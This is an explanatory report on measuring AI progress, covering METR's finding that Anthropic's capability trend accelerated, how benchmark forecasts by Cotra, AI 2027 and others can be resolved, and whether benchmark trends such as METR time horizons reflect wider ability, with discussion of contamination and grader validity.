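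The ratio dropped to 1.4 when METR added other companies' models, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would inflate its ratio, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Brinsa raises a related concern that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the same later progress look like a bigger acceleration.

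Mowshowitz compares METR's ratio of 1.9 with about 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and attributes METR's higher figure to the additional unreleased internal models. The 1.7 is well inside METR's interval, so the two figures don't conflict.

### What METR thinks caused it

METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, 80% of the increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. For AI alone to double the pace, the total would have to be 2.25 times the old rate. Whether the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace depends on how one reads "plausibly attributable".

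The interviews support a large role for AI but don't quantify it. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay points to a third, who favored a factor other than AI that is redacted in the quote.

Anthropic employees also estimated, in informal Slack polls answered by emoji, that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already objected in May to Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, a researcher who codes 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run.

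Much of the stronger evidence is redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Even the full evidence might not give a clear answer, since METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

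### A jump at Mythos

The main alternative to a lasting speed-up is a single jump. Mythos Preview may have been unusually good, perhaps because it was bigger, and progress may then have returned to its old pace. The result for Opus 4.7 is consistent with this, and so are the scores of Anthropic's public models on Epoch's index. The table compares those models' rate of improvement since November 2025 with the earlier rate of 13.2 points a year.

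| Models in the later line | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
| The same four and Opus 5 | 15.9 | 1.2 |
| Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 18.5 | 1.4 |

The first four models stay close to the old trend, but Fable 5 came out twelve days after Opus 4.8 and scored 4.8 points higher. With only five models in the last row, the 95% margin on the slope is about ±14 points a year. Public data up to August 2026 therefore can't distinguish a slowdown from a doubling, let alone a one-time jump from a change in slope.

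A high slope ratio doesn't rule out a jump either. Suppose the only unusual event in the year to October 2026 was a 5.8-point jump halfway through. If the scores are spread evenly over the year, fitting two joined lines would give a ratio of about 1.5, and fitting two separate lines would give about 1.6. Both ratios fall within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The two explanations differ more in where the latest models should be. A one-time jump would leave them 5.8 points above the old line however much time passes, while a year at 1.9 times the old pace would put them about 12 points above it. The newer, unreleased models are therefore important evidence, and METR's answer relies on them. As Brinsa describes it, they made a lasting change of trend look more plausible than a one-time jump.

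The chart could reflect both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways, including public models only, Opus models only, and the largest model family at each date. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the points well. The ratio rose to 1.69 when dprkay allowed ten weeks before an early version of Mythos Preview began to speed up research. On this reading, the change is real but smaller than METR's headline figure. dprkay suspects that the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about 2 times only recently.

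One of the replots also shows that these slopes are fragile. With the Mythos models removed, the rest rise at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The lower line can't keep rising faster than the upper one for long without crossing it. dprkay suggests that the smaller models may have been catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs, in which case part of their rate of improvement is temporary.

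### A late arrival of reasoning training

Another explanation is that the new slope is real but has a different cause. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread opened in 2024, argues that the industry's 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled. Perhaps both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, Anthropic a year later.

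Epoch's data fit the first part of this well. OpenAI's best score rose only 2.9 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then 25 points in the 19 months from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's best score rose 11.5 points a year from Claude 2 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 13.5 a year from then to Sonnet 4.5, with no obvious break. Anthropic's later doubling is harder to see. The public models up to August give a ratio of 1.4 at most, with a very wide margin of error.

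Epoch's line for reasoning models also gives some support. In June 2026 it predicted 161.9 for a record-setting model, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. The industry's best public model was close to a line that had been straight since September 2024, as one would expect if Anthropic was catching up. METR's finding about training compute counts somewhat against this explanation, since expanding reinforcement learning usually takes a lot of compute, but a company could change its training methods without increasing total compute any faster.

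Popst, a forum commenter, adds that the 2024 acceleration came at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help. If progress could speed up then without AI doing the research, it could do so again. Popst also says the acceleration may be temporary, because the companies are expanding expensive methods from a very low base.

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI help had nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, a company with similar models, such as OpenAI, should see a similar speedup. OpenAI's November data show that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen by a similar amount. But the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is a reasonable argument against measuring productivity by code output. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which may use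 its models differently, and experiments may be getting better without becoming more numerous.

### What anyone outside can check

Some of the dispute is open to anyone with a spreadsheet, but the parts that matter most for the threshold are not.

| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public models have risen faster on the ECI since late 2025, by an uncertain amount | Anyone, using Epoch's data |
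| The points on METR's AECI chart fit a steeper line after October 2025 | Anyone can redraw the chart, as dprkay did |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | METR saw compute data, and readers rely on its word |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration | METR's own guess, from evidence that is partly redacted |
| The unreleased models deserve their AECI scores | Nobody outside Anthropic, since METR did not run them |
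| How Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety | Nobody outside, since Anthropic dropped a planned check midway |

METR's judgement deserves some trust because it disclosed the redactions, the conflict of interest and the dropped check. It also says that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even readers who trust METR completely have reason to treat the estimate as tentative, because METR does. Without METR's judgement, the remaining evidence is a chart with a few unnamed points and a set of public scores too noisy to settle the question.

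Later scores will make it possible to check some of this. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, its best public ECI score should eventually rise by about 26 points a year instead of 13. With scores as noisy as in the earlier examples, four record-setting models spread over nine months would usually be enough to tell those rates apart. Epoch would have to score all four with the same edition of the index, and models released soon after Mythos should not count, because a jump would affect their scores too.

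## Settling forecasts that named a benchmark

Later scores settle an argument only if people agreed beforehand which scores count and what happens if the test changes. Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of METR's longest time horizon specified the measure, the success rate and the deadline, but with less than a month left, it is still unclear how to score the forecast.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

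When Cotra made the forecast on 14 January, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the record would be slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Growth might have sped up recently, so Cotra raised the median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours.

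The record and METR's estimates then changed quickly. Natural 20's *The scariest chart in AI* gives 14.5 hours as the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval reaching 98 hours. Eleven days later METR corrected its curve fitting, and the estimate dropped to about 12 hours. In March METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports the result as "at least 16 hours". In November METR replaced the task suite with TH2. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

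| Published in 2026 | Model and suite | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Claude Opus 4.6, TH1.1 | 14.5 hours | Up to 98 hours |
| 3 March | The same, corrected | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| 8 May | Claude Mythos Preview (early), TH1.1 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| 20 November | GPT-6 Astra, TH2 | About a work week | Not given by Faisal |

TH1.1 alone cannot settle the forecast. The Mythos Preview figure is above Cotra's 20th percentile, but its interval contains 15, 24 and 40 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already called the suite "nearly saturated". If we treat the corrected interval for Opus 4.6's February result as a rough probability distribution, there was about a one in five chance that its true horizon was already over 24 hours.

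Counting TH2 is the more natural reading of the forecast, because Cotra asked for the longest horizon METR *reported* and noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately. A work week is about 40 hours, which is above the forecast's median and right at its 80th percentile, so the January forecast would be too low, but not badly so. However, Faisal gives no success rate for the work-week figure and notes that most human times in the new suite are estimates. If the task lengths are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible for TH1.1, the 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92.

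Cotra gave up on the forecast much earlier. By March, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The January forecast implied a chance of about 1% for 100 hours or more, if its upper half followed a lognormal curve (a bell curve in the logarithm of hours). So far the January median looks closer than the March guess, since 40 hours is 0.7 of a doubling above the median of 24 hours and 1.3 doublings below 100. Newer models could still change that before the deadline.

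It is also unclear what an hour means for tasks this long. Cotra points out that a team can split up a month-long project, while a one-hour debugging task has to stay with one person. A colleague suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. Solo and team times are nearly the same up to about 20 hours but could diverge rapidly beyond that, in the range the forecast covers. The choice of tasks matters even more. METR (2026) warned in January that different reasonable ways of extending the suite could give quite different trends. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of "years to decades" by the end of 2026 on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and both this prediction and Cotra's could come true for the same model.

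Cotra's companion forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is easier to assess. It put the top score at 169 by the same deadline, up from 154. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives that model the top score, 166. The top score has risen 12 of the predicted 15 points, and the shortfall is about as large as the uncertainty in a single score. Cotra made both forecasts on the same day, and seems to have predicted slightly too much progress on this index and slightly too little on the other measure.

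### AI 2027's predictions for 2025

The scenario AI 2027 came out in April 2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) notes that the scenario's chapter on mid-2025 contains only two quantitative predictions. "Mid-2025 agents" would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. The scenario gives a starting score for OSWorld (38%) but not for SWE-bench Verified. It doesn't specify an exact date or a number of attempts for either, so readers who used the end of August as the deadline chose that date themselves.

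The SWE-bench prediction failed on any reasonable reading, but the size of the miss varies a lot between readings. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), written by the scenario's authors, starts from 72% and counts Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the result. The 72% matches the score OpenAI had announced for o3, which was not yet on sale. Forum readers preferred the public leaderboard, where the best score in April was about 62%, or scores from systems that make several attempts and pick one.

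| Scores counted | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Share of the predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced models, one attempt | 72% | 74.5% | 19% |
| Public leaderboard, one attempt | 62.4% | 74.5% | 54% |
| Several attempts, one chosen | 70.3% | 80.2% | 67% |

One reader also cited 83.9% for OpenAI's codex-1, but that was a pass@8 score. The record didn't pass 85% until spring 2026. By then OpenAI's audit had implied that a model solving every sound problem would score only about 84%, so the target may have been slightly higher than a model could fairly reach.

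The OSWorld prediction was much more accurate. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that agents reached the predicted level only weeks late, when a GPT-5 system that made ten attempts at each task scored about 70% in October. But the score was on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. A delay of a few weeks also matters more for a short forecast than for a long one. Reaching a target in six months instead of the predicted five implies progress at five-sixths of the predicted pace.

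The AI Futures Project combined these and other predictions into an overall pace of about 65% of the scenario's. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the project averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The project had a sensible reason for its method, but it chose the method after seeing the results, and the choice changes the estimate by up to 19 points.

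The AI 2027 forecasters also found that one of their published graphs did not match their model's predictions. The graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In tdko's August 2025 thread, a reader had compared this with GPT-5's 25 minutes and called the gap strong evidence against AI 2027's faster-than-exponential model. The reader had tested the graph correctly, and progress in 2025 ran at 0.66 times the pace it showed. Measured against a central curve from the actual model, progress ran at 1.04 times the predicted pace.

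### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared what had happened by October with forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), AI experts, the public and AI company leaders. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
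|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

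Todd was more bullish than most on the first two, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did better, and only company leaders tended to be too optimistic. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one since 2024. Todd says they were too low partly because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last.

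The method makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. Record scores can only go up, so a check in October can prove that a December forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. Todd's median of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may well be too high, but it can't be counted as a miss yet.

The FrontierMath forecast and the 94% result also involve different versions of the benchmark. Todd made the forecast before Epoch corrected it in June 2026, and a score like 94% only became realistic after the correction. The forecast was too low even without the corrected version, because the 40% score from 2025 was already above Todd's 32%. Todd also describes 94% as arriving more than three years early, compared with a forecast of 97% for 2030. That comparison is weaker because it uses the corrected test and a score still three points below the forecast.

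There are few questions, and their answers probably depend on much of the same underlying progress. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell within the stated interval. The other two predicted slower progress than occurred. If those were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more about a quarter of the time. Todd also scored several informal statements from an earlier article, which required the author to interpret their own wording.

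Another set of forecasters did well on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who answered an AI Digest survey around the end of 2024. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on two other benchmarks, too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 80.9%) and almost exactly right on RE-Bench. They were not a typical group, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" therefore fits the LEAP groups better than it fits people who follow AI closely.

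Todd's best evidence is from mathematics and involves no benchmark. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would first solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, but reports that AI seems to have done it in September 2026. If so, the median forecast was off by about 28 years, which would be a miss under any benchmark version or scoring rule.

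### Writing a resolution rule

A resolution rule specifies in writing which source and which number will settle a forecast. Forecasting platforms need one for every question because users bet on the outcome. One option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* reads, "The METR time horizon will exceed 20 hours". Traders put it at 90% early in the year. The answer depends on the success rate, the task suite and the rule for lower bounds, none of which the option itself specifies.

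| Reading | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| 50% horizon, TH1.1 only | Unknown, since METR reported "at least 16 hours" |
| 50% horizon, newest suite | Yes, if the work-week figure is a 50% horizon |
| 80% horizon | No sign of it |
| Whole 95% interval above 20 hours, TH1.1 | No |

Traders on a similar market, Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026*, anticipated this problem. One wrote that the result might depend on the method METR announced for longer tasks. Another reported a rough poll of METR staff, taken when the record time horizon was still 2 hours 42 minutes. On average, staff gave a 68% chance that the 50% horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 (12 answers) and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours (10 answers). Both estimates were conditional on METR still reporting "something analogous to today's time horizon metric", which staff thought only about 60% likely.

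That condition makes the forecasts more honest, but quoting the 68% without it overstates what staff believed. Multiplying the two numbers gives about a 41% chance that METR would report a comparable figure above 16 hours, and about 17% for 32 hours. "Analogous" also needs a definition, since someone has to decide whether TH2 qualifies.

The cases above suggest what a rule should cover.

| What to fix in advance | What happened without it |
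|---|---|
| The source, and the moment to read it | Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 to 12 hours in eleven days. Epoch changed its OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing. |
| What to do after a revision | OSWorld became OSWorld-Verified, and TH1.1 became TH2. |
| What to do after a withdrawal | OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories, so a question about it had no answer. |
| How to treat a lower bound | "At least 16 hours" can't settle a question about 24. |
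| How to treat intervals | All three of Cotra's percentiles fell inside METR's interval. |
| Which models and how many attempts count | AI 2027's SWE-bench prediction came 19% or 67% true. |
| What to do with missing tasks | The RE-Bench result of 1.13 covered only five of seven tasks. |

Missing tasks can greatly change a model's average score. RE-Bench scores the starting code as 0 and a strong human solution as 1. If the model had made no progress on the two missing tasks, its average would have been 0.81, well below the forecast of 1.1.

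A rule for a 2027 version of Cotra's forecast could read as follows:

> The answer is the highest 50% time horizon for any model listed on METR's time-horizon page at noon UTC on 31 December 2027, using the newest task suite shown there. If METR gives only a lower bound, thresholds below that bound count as passed and higher ones as unknown. A threshold inside the 95% interval counts as a narrow hit or miss. If METR no longer publishes a 50% horizon in human working time, the question is void. Later corrections do not change the answer.

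This rule, applied to METR's page in May 2026, would have counted 15 hours as narrowly passed and left it unknown whether 24 and 40 hours had been passed. Following the newest suite keeps the question answerable but lets the measured quantity change, while sticking to one suite prevents that change but may leave the question unanswered. A METR researcher replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thought METR might be able to tell next year whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether a horizon exceeds 200 hours.

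Forecasting a ratio avoids part of this problem. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours was five times Opus 4.5's horizon, so Cotra could instead have forecast that the best model at the end of 2026 would have at least five times Opus 4.5's horizon on the same suite. If every task length were wrong by the same factor, the error would cancel. METR would have to run Opus 4.5 on the new tasks, which is easy to arrange in advance but may be impossible once Anthropic withdraws the model.

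### When a miss counts against the wider view

People usually care about a benchmark forecast because of a larger claim, such as that AI will soon automate its own research. A missed forecast may be weak evidence about that claim. Even with well-judged medians, half of all outcomes should fall above the median and half below it, and the benchmark may be faulty. The forecaster may also doubt that benchmarks track what matters. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone can hold that view and still expect fast progress on benchmarks.

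A miss should count for more when the rival views disagreed more strongly about the result. If a fast-progress view gave a benchmark result probability a and a slow-progress view gave it b, a miss multiplies the odds in favour of the fast view by (1 − a)/(1 − b). With a at 80% and b at 30%, someone who started at 50% on the fast view should drop to 22%, but with a at 55% and b at 45%, they should drop only to 45%. This calculation is impossible when forecasters don't say what their view predicts along the way. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one with intermediate predictions would have been better.

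Before GPT-5's release, Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. METR's record passed 8 hours the following February, about six months later than in the very fast scenario.

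A larger test can be settled on 31 December 2026. The AI Futures Project says that a central trajectory at AI 2027's speed implies an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by then. Todd thinks a forecast of 6 hours is on track. If that is right, the trajectory will miss by a factor of 20, or more than four doublings, which is far more than the known errors in task lengths could explain. AI 2027's authors presented the scenario as faster than their median expectation, so a miss would not refute everything they believe about AI, but it would be strong evidence against automated research taking off in 2027 by the route their model describes.

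## What a benchmark trend shows about wider ability

A correct benchmark forecast can still mislead people if the benchmark measures something narrower than the ability they care about. METR's time-horizon graph is a common example. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople post it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. But the graph shows success on technical tasks, nearly all of which a program can grade.

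To get from "scores on benchmark B rose" to "ability A rose by a similar amount", we need four premises:

1. The tasks in B are a fair sample of the work that A covers.
2. Training on the test did not inflate the scores.
3. The grader rewards what matters in A.
4. The relation between B and A stayed the same over the period.

A trend can remain valid despite unrepresentative tasks or a lenient grader if the resulting error stays the same size throughout. A stable relation between benchmark scores and wider ability therefore matters most for claims about the rate of progress.

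### Whether the tasks represent the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of educational and intelligence testing. Stanford HAI's guide defines validity more broadly, as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores. A benchmark is therefore valid only for a particular claim, and the same score can support a modest claim but give little support to a more ambitious one.

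When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it listed a GPQA score of 87% under the label "graduate-level reasoning". In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel (2025), who co-wrote the guide, imagines three people reading that score. A developer wants to say that the model reasons at graduate level, a researcher wants to know if it can write a paper, and a student wants help with school homework. The table lists the questions Reuel would ask and what each would require here.

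| Kind of validity | Question | Applied to "graduate-level reasoning" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | GPQA covers three sciences, in multiple-choice form only |
| Criterion | Do scores match a known standard or predict real outcomes? | Models with higher scores should also do better graduate work |
| Construct | Has someone split the ability into measurable parts and justified the split? | Someone must show that choosing the right option requires reasoning and not just recall |
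| External | Do the results hold in other settings? | Models should also do well in other fields and on open-ended questions |

Reuel concludes that the inference from GPQA to graduate-level reasoning is far too broad. The homework claim is narrower, but GPQA doesn't test it either, since explaining an answer to a teenager is a different task from picking a multiple-choice option.

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ho and colleagues gave each model a single capability number, and these numbers explained about 86% of the variation in scores across 38 benchmarks. A high GPQA score therefore predicts success well beyond GPQA. This is evidence of a broad ability, but it comes entirely from other benchmarks, which may fail to measure the same abilities that GPQA misses.

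People can also disagree about what AI systems can do because they use one word for different abilities. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that some researchers called GPT-4 an early form of general intelligence, while Yann LeCun considers current systems less smart than a house cat. They were judging different things, such as breadth of performance and the ability to plan. Nguyen suggests that separate words for each would make such disputes easier to resolve.

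A sample of software tasks can be far from representative of other kinds of work. METR found that time horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within AI research, benchmarks mostly cover the parts that are easy to specify. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own use of coding agents, sorted the agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. METR's tests of judgment in November gave similarly weak results.

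In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 papers on the faults of benchmarks. They cite the reuse of tests built for other purposes as one cause of poor sampling, noting that more than 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer vision papers came from other domains. They deliberately collected criticism, so their review can't show how common each fault is.

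The best reply is that METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at different levels. If that holds generally, performance on software tasks is a fairly good guide to how fast models are improving at work in an office or a kitchen, even though it is a poor guide to what they can do there today.

### Contamination

Contamination happens when a benchmark's questions or answers get into a model's training data. Developers train on huge amounts of web text, so this can happen unintentionally. It can also distort a trend. Newer models train on newer text, which includes more copies and discussions of any published test, so scores can rise from year to year through memorization alone.

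There are four common ways to look for it.

- **Search the training data.** The developer looks for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Outsiders usually can't do this, and the search misses paraphrases and translations.
- **Ask the model to recite.** A tester gives the model half of a problem and checks whether it can supply the rest. Successful recitation of this kind was one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. A model that can't recite a problem may still have learned from it.
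- **Shuffle the questions.** A model that has never seen the test file has no reason to find the published order of the questions more probable than any other. If it gives the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random orders, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. This requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to text.
- **Write new questions.** A tester compares scores on the old test with scores on new questions of the same kind and difficulty.

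The last method measures how much contamination inflates the score. Suppose a model gets 90% on 200 old questions and 80% on 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200), or 3.5 points, so a 10-point drop is unlikely to be luck. But the new questions might be harder. To check, the tester can run a model whose training ended before the old test was published. If the two sets are equally hard, that model should score about the same on both.

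None of these methods detects a developer who trains on the same kinds of task without using the test itself. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the paper on HCAST, METR's main source of tasks, describes every HCAST task. Only 14 samples in METR's original suite took people between one and four hours, and most HCAST tasks about that long are cybersecurity challenges or machine learning engineering. A developer could hire contractors to write similar tasks, then train a model on them.

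Such training may make a model better at cybersecurity, in which case the higher score would reflect a real improvement in that skill. But other skills may not have improved as much. Keeping the test private doesn't solve this problem if developers know what kinds of task it contains.

### Whether the grader rewards useful work

METR's merge study tested whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests is good enough to use. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one into the project. Because maintainers are sometimes strict or inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. To adjust for this, METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

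Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted merge rate was about 24 points lower than the benchmark score.

METR doesn't treat this as a hard limit on what the models can do. A human contributor normally gets comments from a maintainer and revises the code, while the agents had only one attempt. Some complaints were about code quality, which matters more in a large shared project than in a script someone will use once. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so current ones may do better. The study is good evidence that code can pass tests without being mergeable, and that people who assume passing code is mergeable will overestimate these agents.

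### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a much bigger claim about the gap between benchmarks and real work. He compares projected time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does research tasks inside those companies. Two of the projections convert ECI scores into METR-style horizons, and the third comes from AI 2027's original scenario. All the figures are for 80% success.

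| Projection | Ratio to OpenAI's internal horizon | Ratio to Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| From the ECI score of the matching model | 33 | 41 |
| AI 2027's original scenario | 111 | 114 |
| From the best ECI score on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The projection in the last row is 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. If the top row uses the same internal figures, its projected horizons are between 6 and 7 hours. Naam also argues that the gap between projected and internal horizons is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

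In OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier reviews what researchers asked coding agents to do and judges whether the agents succeeded. OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excludes those with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In November OpenAI used an updated method and counted tasks completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two ranges of task length. The lower half of the table shows what these results imply if we draw a METR-style curve through two points, placing each at its range's logarithmic midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

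| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This rough calculation supports Naam's figure of about 12 minutes, but any such figure is sensitive to small changes in the success rates. Both rates are far below 80%, so estimating the 80% horizon requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks. If October's rate were 34% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes, and if it were 36%, the horizon would be 13 minutes. Success rates for shorter tasks would give a much more precise estimate.

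The short horizon is compatible with another statement in the September report. OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That statement describes what the system can sometimes do with direction, while the horizon describes what it does reliably alone.

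Most of Google's evidence concerns its research as a whole. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. That fits Naam's general picture, but it describes the speed of research rather than the length of tasks, which is what a time horizon measures. Anyone who quotes the ratio of 41 should first check how Google estimated task lengths and judged success.

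### Objections to the comparison

Naam compares real work with a projection, and METR has not measured these models at the projected horizons. The highest measured 80% horizon in Todd's comparison is about 3 hours, which METR's record reached in April. That is 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, though the 3-hour figure is for an earlier model. Error in the ECI scores is unlikely to explain the rest. If the ECI rises 14 points a year while horizons double 2.8 times, one doubling corresponds to 5 points. A 33-fold ratio is five doublings, so the score would have to be wrong by 25 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and GPT-5's. The conversion from points to hours could still be wrong, especially at lengths where METR had few tasks.

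Differences between companies explain much of the largest ratios. The best ECI score may belong to another developer's model, and critics suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead. Matching the model reduces the ratio for OpenAI from 133 to 33. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic says Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic's figure is a share of all work, while OpenAI's is a success rate on the work it delegated, so comparing them can't show which company's agents are better.

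METR and OpenAI also use different tasks and estimate hours differently. METR tests every model on the same suite, and its times are for a skilled person new to the project. OpenAI's tasks are whatever researchers delegated that month, and its estimates may assume someone who already knows the code. If such a person needs a fifth of a newcomer's time, a task METR rates at one hour would count as 12 minutes at OpenAI, and the ratio of 33 would fall to about 7.

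Some real tasks are also impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a problem whose cause lies in another team's system, or to make a bad idea work. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but a company's logs will contain some. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, about what METR finds, the impossible tasks would make the measured 80% horizon 2.2 times shorter. If 15% of tasks were impossible, it would be 5 times shorter, and at 20% there would be no 80% horizon, however good the agent was.

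If the hours differed fivefold and 10% of the tasks were impossible, the ratio would fall from 33 to about 3. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody has published the real ones. But the example shows that ordinary differences in definition could produce most of the ratio, so the ratio doesn't measure how far METR overstates the ability of AI.

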